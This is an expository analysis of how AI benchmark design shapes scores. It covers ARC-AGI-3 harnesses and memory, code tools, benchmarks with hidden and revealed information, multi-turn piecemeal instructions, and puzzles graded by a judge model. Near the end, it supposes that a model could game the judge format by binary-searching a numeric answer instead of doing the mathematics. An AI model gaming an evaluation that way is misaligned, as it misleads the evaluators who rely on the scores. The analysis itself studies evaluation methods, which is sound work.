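In September 2026, ARC Prize began to report results from two harnesses. Its Standard harness carries forward the notes that the model chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, much as OpenAI had done. GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7% in the first and 99.9% in the second, at different reasoning settings. The full results on the official test set show how much more the harness mattered than the amount of reasoning:

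| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning setting hardly affected the score with the adapter but changed it by up to 45 percentage points in the Standard harness, presumably because a model that has to reconstruct the game on every turn needs to reason more each time. Better memory also saved money. The cheapest Standard run cost $26,098, more than any adapter run. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

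Lost reasoning alone does not easily explain the bottom row of the table. With reasoning set to "none", the adapter still raised the score by 61.5 points. If that setting really switches off private reasoning, the adapter had none to preserve, so most of the gain must come from other things it keeps, such as a longer record of the game and the model's visible text. Astra also did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model without private reasoning puts more of its thinking into its visible notes, which the Standard harness does keep.

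Astra took good notes. ARC Prize found that Astra had developed a compact notation for each game, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a series of moves. Other entries recorded which screen positions operated which controls, or where the player stood and what it was carrying. Even so, Astra scored more than 35 points lower with notes like these than with the adapter.

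Newer models have not closed the gap. ARC Prize published the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives several scores from both harnesses. The table combines these scores with the official scores for earlier models. For Claude Fable 5.2, it also includes a higher figure from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date of result (2026) | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
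|---|---|---|---|
| March | All frontier models | below 1% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The results page lists a single ARC-AGI-3 score for each model and doesn't name the harness. Its 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 is presumably an adapter score, since it is far above the model's Standard score. The page also lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95%, a difference of 92 points in two months. With the Standard harness for both, the gain is 55 points, which is still large, but more than a third of the 92-point difference came from the change of harness.

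### A common harness or the provider's own

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a minimal interface that is the same for every provider. If each company could bring its own software, a difference in scores might reflect the companies' engineering rather than their models. The harness also leaves the model to decide what to write down, which is part of what ARC Prize wants to test. ARC Prize expects a future artificial general intelligence to solve the games under these conditions.

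OpenAI argues for using the provider's own settings because no benchmark tests a model in isolation. Its models have access to their earlier reasoning both in training and in its products. If a harness removes that reasoning, it tests the model under conditions users seldom encounter, so a low score doesn't show what the system can do.

The choice between the adapter and the Standard harness can reverse a ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra is 2.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with the adapter and 10.9 points behind it in the Standard harness. Both comparisons are valid, but they measure different things. The adapter scores are close to 100%, so they mainly show that both systems can play the games. The Standard scores suggest that Claude Fable 5.2 does better than GPT-6.2 Astra when each has to rely on its own notes.

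Using the same harness for every model isn't necessarily neutral, because identical rules do more harm to a model that depends on its private reasoning than to one that puts its conclusions in visible text. The interface used to reach a model can also affect its score. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an older interface that lacked some features. If it did, part of the difference between companies' scores came from the interface rather than the models.

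The adapter gives a fairer comparison with people. The human participants had no scratch pad, but they could remember their thoughts from one key press to the next. A player who has worked out that one key rotates a piece still knows it on the next move. Under the Standard harness, a model loses that knowledge unless it has written it down, so the human baseline and the Standard score measure performance on different tasks.

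### Code tools

A code tool, unlike memory, gives a model something that the human players didn't have. A model that can write and run programs can build a copy of the game as it understands it and try thousands of moves there before making one in the real game. ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions that affect the real game, so these trial moves don't count toward the model's score.

ARC Prize tested Astra in such a set-up, a harness called PRO-LONG that gives the model a sandbox for running its own code. For each game, Astra wrote programs to read the screen, predict what would happen and plan a route. In tu93, a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding its way, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. A fourth program compared Astra's predictions with what happened. ARC Prize attributes the results to the model and its tools together, because the human testers had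 no code interpreter.

Unlike the Battleship program, these tools contained no knowledge of the game, so Astra had to discover the rules of each game before it could write them as code. A tool-assisted score therefore still depends on how well the model explores, but much less on whether it can carry out a long search without losing track.

NVIDIA (2026) showed how much the surrounding software can help a weaker model. It put Claude Opus 5 inside AVO, an agent it had first built to improve code that runs on graphics chips. AVO has a lasting memory, tools for writing and running code, and a supervisor that can step in when progress stalls. In this setup, Claude Opus 5 completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games and scored 100%. It also used 12% fewer actions than *VISTA*, another agent tested on those games.

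NVIDIA compares this with a baseline of 30%, but that figure matches the model's score on the official test set. The public games may be easier. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on them and 7.8% on the official set in the official harness. Developers can also replay the public games as often as they like while they build an agent. ARC Prize reports that an entrant at an earlier stage of its competition found that results on the public games didn't reliably predict leaderboard scores. The gain from 30% to 100% therefore probably overstates the improvement, and it combines the effects of the memory, the tools and the supervisor.

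The competition is a harder test because entrants can't see the games in advance and their agents run offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with an open model on a single graphics card in nine hours. The agent uses short series of actions to test its ideas about a game. It saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files, which remain when the conversation outgrows the model's context.

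The list of ruled-out hypotheses serves the same purpose as a feasible set. Without it, a model that has lost its early observations may waste actions testing the same wrong idea again. Frieder does not attribute the score to the files alone. The agent also depended on methods for fitting a large model onto one card, and one submission used weights trained on records of earlier runs.

Simpler designs sometimes do as well as complex ones, or better. ARC Prize's account of the earlier stage also describes a prize-winning entry whose best run had all its extra machinery switched off. PRO-LONG keeps the history in an outside log and retrieves only the parts the model needs. According to Strands Agents, which built its own agent on this idea, the method reached scores similar to those of two harnesses that were more specialised, while using 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens.

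## The same problems with the information hidden and revealed

A model may fail an interactive problem because it never obtained the right information, or because it could not have solved the problem even with that information. A static version of the same problem can separate these causes, but only if it leaves the rest of the task unchanged. Researchers have built such versions in several ways, and each takes away a different part of the work. For the four-number game, with 3 as the hidden number, the versions would look like this:

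| What the solver receives | What it still has to do |
|---|---|
| The rules only (the interactive version) | Choose queries, use the replies and decide when to stop |
| The hidden number | Copy it out |
| The replies to all six legal queries | Work out the number |
| "It is odd", then "it is greater than 2", without having to ask | Combine the two facts |
| The fact that the number is odd, and a list of possible queries | Pick a query that would settle the answer |

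### InteractBench with the data hidden

Li and colleagues took 220 of InteractBench's 322 problems from Codeforces, 61 from the ICPC (a contest for university teams), 24 from the International Olympiad in Informatics and 17 from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. Experts rated 85 of the 322 problems easy, 162 medium and 75 hard. Each model wrote ten programs per problem. The table gives the percentage of programs that passed, and its last column gives the percentage of problems that a model would solve with at least one of five programs.

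| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | All | All, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 80.3 | 51.2 | 36.7 | 55.4 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.2 | 53.0 | 34.0 | 54.2 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 64.5 | 27.6 | 10.4 | 33.2 | 51.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.1 | 19.9 | 7.8 | 25.4 | 41.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.8 | 14.1 | 2.1 | 15.9 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 30.8 | 12.3 | 2.4 | 14.8 | 26.2 |

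The table probably leaves out the 24 olympiad problems and covers the other 298, because the five-attempt figures then correspond to whole numbers of problems.

Only two models passed more than about a tenth of the time on hard problems. Gemini-3-Pro's pass rate on these problems rose from 36.7% with one attempt to 59.7% with five, so it could often find a working strategy, but not reliably. These results don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the hidden data, because many programs fail on hard contest problems even when all the data are available at the start.

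### The same 150 problems with the data revealed

To measure the effect of hiding the data, Li and colleagues gave the program the hidden test data at the start on 150 of the problems. The program still had to print a correct final answer under the same checks, but it no longer had to send queries.

| Model | Hidden | Revealed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51.1% | 76.7% | 25.6 points |
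| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 31.3% | 56.0% | 24.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 14.7% | 36.7% | 22.0 points |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning | 5.6% | 9.3% | 3.7 points |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 1.1% | 18.0% | 16.9 points |

The message rules explain at most about half of the difference between the hidden and revealed versions for the three strongest configurations. When the data were hidden, the share of GPT-5.2's programs that ran properly but gave a wrong answer rose from 19% to 31%. The share that failed in any other way rose from 5% to 18%, but some of those failures were query overruns, which come from the search and not from the message rules. The split is nearly the same for both DeepSeek configurations.

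Qwen3-14B, a small open model, did better without reasoning than with it on the revealed problems, but worse on the hidden ones. If hiding the data only made every problem harder, the two versions should have ranked the same way on both.

The revealed scores correspond to 27 and 14 problems out of 150, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about one time in thirty. But much of the reversal comes from faulty programs. With the data hidden, 46% of the non-reasoning version's programs stalled, broke the protocol, failed to compile or had a similar fault, compared with 30% of the reasoning version's. So the reversal is better evidence that a static test doesn't measure the ability to write a working interactive program than that it doesn't measure the ability to choose good queries.

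### How revealing the data changes the algorithm

The gap of 25 points reflects more than the difficulty of obtaining data, because revealing the data can also make the required algorithm much easier. In the search for the k-th zero, for example, simple counting replaces binary search. The change is more extreme in problems that ask for the hidden object itself, such as a number or a tree, where a program with the data only has to read it and print it in the right format.

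GPT-5.2 still failed 23% of the revealed problems, mostly with wrong answers, so not all of them can have been that easy. But a program that fails the hidden version of a problem and passes the revealed one has solved a different algorithmic problem.

An interactive problem is arguably supposed to test whether a model can devise a search that uses few queries, so the need for one is not a confound if the question is only whether the format tests something extra. But that need makes the extra thing hard to identify, because a model may fail by mishandling the exchange of messages even if it understands the search, or by never thinking of binary search.

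A third version, with the data still hidden but no query budget, would help to tell these apart. In the k-th zero problem, a program could query each position in turn, which requires no clever algorithm. The gap between the revealed version and this one would show how much difficulty comes from obtaining data through messages, and the gap between this one and the normal 20-query version would show how much comes from having to search with few queries.

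### All the replies at once

Fan and colleagues left more of the problem intact when they revealed information. For each game, their software lists every legal query, collects all the replies and gives them to the model together. The instance stays hidden, so the model still has to work out the answer.

| Model | Interactive game | All replies at once | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.17% | 54.80% | +5.63 points |
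| Qwen3-max | 43.67% | 46.25% | +2.58 points |
| Deepseek-3.2 | 45.49% | 42.48% | −3.01 points |
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 74.21% | 70.76% | −3.45 points |

Revealing the hidden information raised the four models' scores by less than half a point on average. If choosing queries were the main difficulty in these games, scores should have risen much more. The models mostly seem to have trouble drawing the right conclusion, whether or not they have to ask for the information.

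Gemini-3.1-pro's fall may be larger than it looks. Many of its interactive runs ended because of a badly formatted message, and it succeeded in an estimated 86% of the others. A model that receives all the replies sends only one answer, so it has few chances to make a format error. If such errors were rare in that version, Gemini's success at working out the answer was about 15 points lower there than in the interactive version.

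More information can make a model do worse because the useful replies are harder to find in the full list. An array of six positions has 21 legal sum queries, of which the sample search for the second zero needed three, and an array of 20 positions has 210. A model that plays the game collects only a few replies, each to a question it asked for a reason, and can think again after every one. If it receives the full list instead, it has to pick out the useful replies and combine them in a single response, which probably leaves it less time to reason.

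The answer may also remain uncertain even when the model has all the evidence. In 210 of the 474 games, the model has to find a rule from examples, and in another 147 it has to find the most likely cause of an outcome. Fan and colleagues define both kinds of game so that several rules or causes may fit the same observations.

### Why the two comparisons disagree

The choice of models does not explain the disagreement, because both studies tested DeepSeek-V3.2. Revealing the information raised its score by 22 to 25 points on InteractBench and lowered it by 3 points in the games.

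The most important difference is what the researchers revealed. In the hidden-number game, the InteractBench method would give the solver the number 3, which removes both the search and the inference. The method of Fan and colleagues would give it six replies, which removes only the search, because the solver would still have to infer the number from them.

The solver also differs. Without the queries, a model tested on InteractBench no longer has to plan a whole search strategy in advance. A model that plays a game directly never had to, so it has less to gain from receiving the replies at the start.

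Finally, contest problems often have tight query limits, but models rarely ran out of turns in the games. A model with turns to spare can make up for a poor question by asking another.

A better control would reveal just enough replies to determine the answer. MT-InfoSeek comes close, because its static version supplies only the missing values. With those values, Qwen3-30B solved almost all the logic problems that it often failed in interactive runs. Both versions required the same deduction, and the list of supplied values was short. This comparison is therefore stronger evidence than the other two that hiding information can make a model fail a problem it is able to solve.

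### Choosing one missing fact

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests only the choice of query. The model picks from a list the question that would supply the one missing fact. The logic problems resemble MT-InfoSeek's questions about Alice. In the planning problems, the goal is to find the shortest way to rearrange blocks when part of the starting arrangement is unknown. The mathematics problems come from a set of primary-school exercises.

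| Model | Logic | Planning | Maths in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9% | 42.3% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4% | 47.3% | 84.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 7.5% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 24.5% | 86.8% |

The logic problems are not inherently difficult. A simple program that searches up to five steps deep chose correctly in 81% of them, and one that searches ten steps deep did so in nearly all.

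In *QuestBench*, Li, Kim and Wang tested whether the models failed because they could not solve the underlying problems. They added a missing fact to each problem and asked for the solution. When they counted only the problems that a model had solved with the fact added, the scores on logic hardly changed. GPT-4o solved all 1,150 logic problems this way but chose the right question for only 27.4% of them. They conclude that being able to solve a problem may not be enough to identify what is missing from it.

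The conclusion is plausible, but this filter is too weak to support it for the logic problems. Several different facts can often complete the same problem, and a model passed if it solved at least one of the completed versions. The published averages imply about five such facts per logic problem. Since the answer is true or false, a model that tossed a coin each time would pass with probability

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 \approx 97\%.$$

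Gemma 2 2B, a very small Google model that almost never chose the right question, passed on 96% of the logic problems.

The filter is more useful for planning, because a model is unlikely to guess a valid plan. When only the problems each model could solve were counted, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's score rose from 47% to 54% and GPT-4o's from 24% to 33%. Both models still chose the wrong question in many of these problems. However, the two tasks differ in difficulty, as they did in InteractBench. Solving a completed problem requires one plan that works from a known arrangement, while choosing the right question requires comparing the shortest plans from several possible arrangements.

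All these models are from 2024 or early 2025. GPT-5, a later model, gathered enough information in nearly all of MT-InfoSeek's logic runs, where it could ask several questions and read the replies.

### Information that arrives without a question

The opposite experiment gives the model all the information but spreads it over several turns. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) splits 600 instructions into short pieces. In one, the model must work out how long a boy named Jay needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The first piece is only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The others supply his rate, the target and the melting rate, one per turn.

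A small language model plays the user and reveals at most one piece of information per turn, choosing a relevant one if the tested model asks for something. Because the pieces arrive even if the tested model doesn't ask, it has little need to choose queries, and the test isolates how it uses information over several turns.

The experiment has a good control for wording. In one version, the model gets the original instruction, and in another it gets all the rewritten pieces in a single message. These are Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on four of the six tasks:

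| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Calls to other software | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Arithmetic problems | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |

Across 15 models and six tasks, spreading the pieces over several turns lowered scores by an average of 39% from the original. With all the pieces in one message, scores were 95% of the original, so the rewording lowered them only slightly.

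Models often answer before they have all the facts. In the snowball problem, a model that has been told the rate and the target but not the melting may answer 3 hours. The melting removes 8 snowballs an hour, so the net gain is 12 an hour and the right answer is 5 hours. The model then has to give up its earlier answer, and it has plenty of chances to do so because a wrong answer does not end the conversation. Laban and colleagues (2026) point out in the conference version that each conversation gets credit for its best answer, an advantage the model does not have in the single-message version.

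Repeating the information only partly helps. In one test, the user restated every piece in a final message, and GPT-4o's average over four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6. It averaged 90.9 when the same pieces came in one message with no earlier conversation. The final message gave the model everything it needed in both cases, so the earlier conversation must have lowered its score.

The loss comes mainly from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times per model. Scores in a model's better runs fell by 16% on average, but the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled, so a single run per problem would be a poor guide to what such a model can do.

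Subtracting this loss from the InteractBench gap would be wrong, because the model has no conversation to keep track of in that benchmark. The gap must come from writing the search and handling the messages.

Direct play involves a conversation, yet the models in Fan and colleagues' study gained almost nothing from receiving all the replies at once. One likely reason is that the game rules state that information is missing and that the model must ask for it. Laban and colleagues deliberately gave no such warning, so part of the loss they measured may come from models answering before they had all the information.

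### Newer results on piecemeal instructions

Laban's team later tested models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss shrank only from 39% to 33%, although some models lost just 10–20% on Python tasks. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), all five models again did worse when the instruction came in pieces. The models that scored highest on complete instructions did not always lose the least. Losses were relatively large for database queries and calls to other software, but varied more by model for code and mathematics.

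Speech models show the same mismatch more sharply. *SCB* (2026) reports that a Gemini 2.5 Flash audio model scored 85.0% on complete spoken instructions and 55.0% on instructions in pieces. GPT-4o Realtime scored lower on complete instructions, at 70.0%, but reached 76.6% in pieces. In a control with all the pieces in one message, it scored 81.6%, so the rewording had made the tasks easier for this model and the conversation then made them harder. Without the control, the rise from 70.0% to 76.6% would have looked like a benefit of conversation.

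Models still tend to answer early. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applies the same method to questions that require looking up documents. In one set-up, the assistant attempted an answer in 44% of its turns and asked for clarification in 41%.

Training can reduce the loss. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, trained models to keep a short running summary instead of rereading a growing conversation. They trained only on primary-school arithmetic, but the models also improved on harder mathematics and on questions about long texts. The trained models did better than ordinary ones even when both could see the whole conversation. This suggests that the training also improved how models combine facts, in addition to giving them less text to read.

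The newest models in the other comparisons are GPT-5.2 on InteractBench and GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-pro in the games, all older than GPT-6 Astra. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that the gap between hidden and revealed versions may have narrowed since then, but a high score on hidden problems alone is not enough to determine by how much.

### Puzzles that need a judge

*Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares models' performance with and without interaction. In one of its 46 puzzles, a rude schoolboy knocks a man over and taunts him, and the man is delighted. The explanation is that the boy asked which class the man was in, and the man, who is nearly 30, was pleased to look so young. The model has 20 rounds in which to question a judge or propose an explanation. The judge, another language model that knows the solution, answers questions with "yes", "no", "both"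 or "irrelevant".

Without any questions, all six models scored 0%. With 20 rounds, Gemini-3-flash solved 30.4% of the puzzles, GPT-5-mini 17.4% and Qwen3-max 4.3%. The 0% scores rule out memorised solutions and easy guesses, but they are partly due to the choice of puzzles, since Yue and colleagues kept only those whose solutions can't be determined from the story alone. The scores show that the models need the missing information, but a person with no skill at asking questions would need it too.

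The comparison also gives the interactive player more attempts. A wrong explanation uses a round but does not end the run, and the reply "incorrect" is a clue. In a published run, a model proposed a nearly complete explanation in round 17, learned that it was wrong, asked two more questions and succeeded in round 20. A fairer baseline would let the model propose 20 explanations without asking questions.

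### Whether the judge does the mathematics

Yue and colleagues used the same format for 52 problems from the mathematics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. A model could submit an answer or ask the judge, which had a reference solution, whether an intermediate claim was true. Grok-4.1-fast solved 76.9% of the problems this way, GPT-5-mini 73.1% and Kimi-k2 34.6%.

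For comparison, each model also made several independent attempts without a judge, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. Yue and colleagues chose the number of attempts to roughly match the token use of one interactive run. The results were roughly 20–50% lower than with the judge, which they interpret as a sign that repeated attempts underestimate what models can do.

The token match is doubtful. Under it, Grok gets one attempt and GPT-5-mini two, whereas the interactive player can submit an answer, learn that it is wrong and try again within its 20 turns. The token counts are also very low. GPT-5-mini averaged 244 tokens per attempt and 479 per interactive run. If these figures leave out private reasoning, as seems likely, a model that reasons before each of eight or nine turns used far more computation than the comparison suggests.

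A larger problem is that the judge supplies information. One published run concerns a list of $n$ different whole numbers between $-k$ and $k$, where $n$ is odd. Each day, one replaces two numbers $x$ and $y$ with $x+y$ and $-x-y$. The task is to count the starting lists that cannot become all zeros after $n$ days.

The model suggested several conditions, and the judge rejected the first four. The sixth question asked whether a list can reach all zeros exactly when it contains 0 or a pair of opposite numbers, and the judge said yes. The rest was easy. An impossible list contains $n$ different absolute values out of $k$, each with either sign, which gives

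$$\binom{k}{n} 2^n.$$

The hard part is proving the condition. The reference solution tracks the number of zeros minus a measure of how far the list is from being made up of opposite pairs. For a list without 0 or an opposite pair, this quantity starts at $-n$ and would have to reach $n$. Each of the $n$ steps can raise it by at most 2, so every step would have to raise it by exactly 2. Such steps never change whether the number of zeros is odd or even. Since $n$ is odd, they cannot take the list from no zeros to $n$ zeros.

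The model did none of this in its messages, because it could rely on the judge's "yes" instead of a proof. It did think of the right condition, which is real mathematical work, and it used the confirmation correctly. The run therefore measures how well a model proposes ideas when someone else can check them. Repeated attempts are a harder test because the model has to check its ideas itself.

The format even allows a model to avoid the mathematics. If the answer is a whole number up to 500,000, a model could find it by binary search in 19 questions and still have a turn left to submit it. The published run shows no sign of this, but a high score alone would not rule it out.

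The wide spread between Grok and Kimi shows that the judge's information isn't sufficient by itself. Some of that spread may just reflect how good the models are at mathematics without help. Grok also had the advantage of a judge that was another copy of the same model. When Yue and colleagues changed the judge, Gemini-3-flash scored between 59.6% and 69.2% and stayed ahead of DeepSeek-v3.2 and Kimi-k2, but that test did not include Grok as a player.

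Two changes would separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of supplied information. If the judge always replied "irrelevant", the model would have the same number of turns to think but get no help. Allowing only one final answer would remove the benefit of repeated guesses.

The third task in *Interactive Benchmarks* suggests that the gain from asking questions depends heavily on how much each reply reveals. The model has to reproduce a web page from a short description, and after each draft it may ask one yes-or-no question about the target. A reply usually settles a single detail, such as whether the page has a list of related posts. Going from one round to 20 raised Grok's score from 53.2 to 57.1 and Kimi-k2's from 48.9 to 49.0. These gains are much smaller than those in mathematics, where one "yes" could confirm the central step of a solution.
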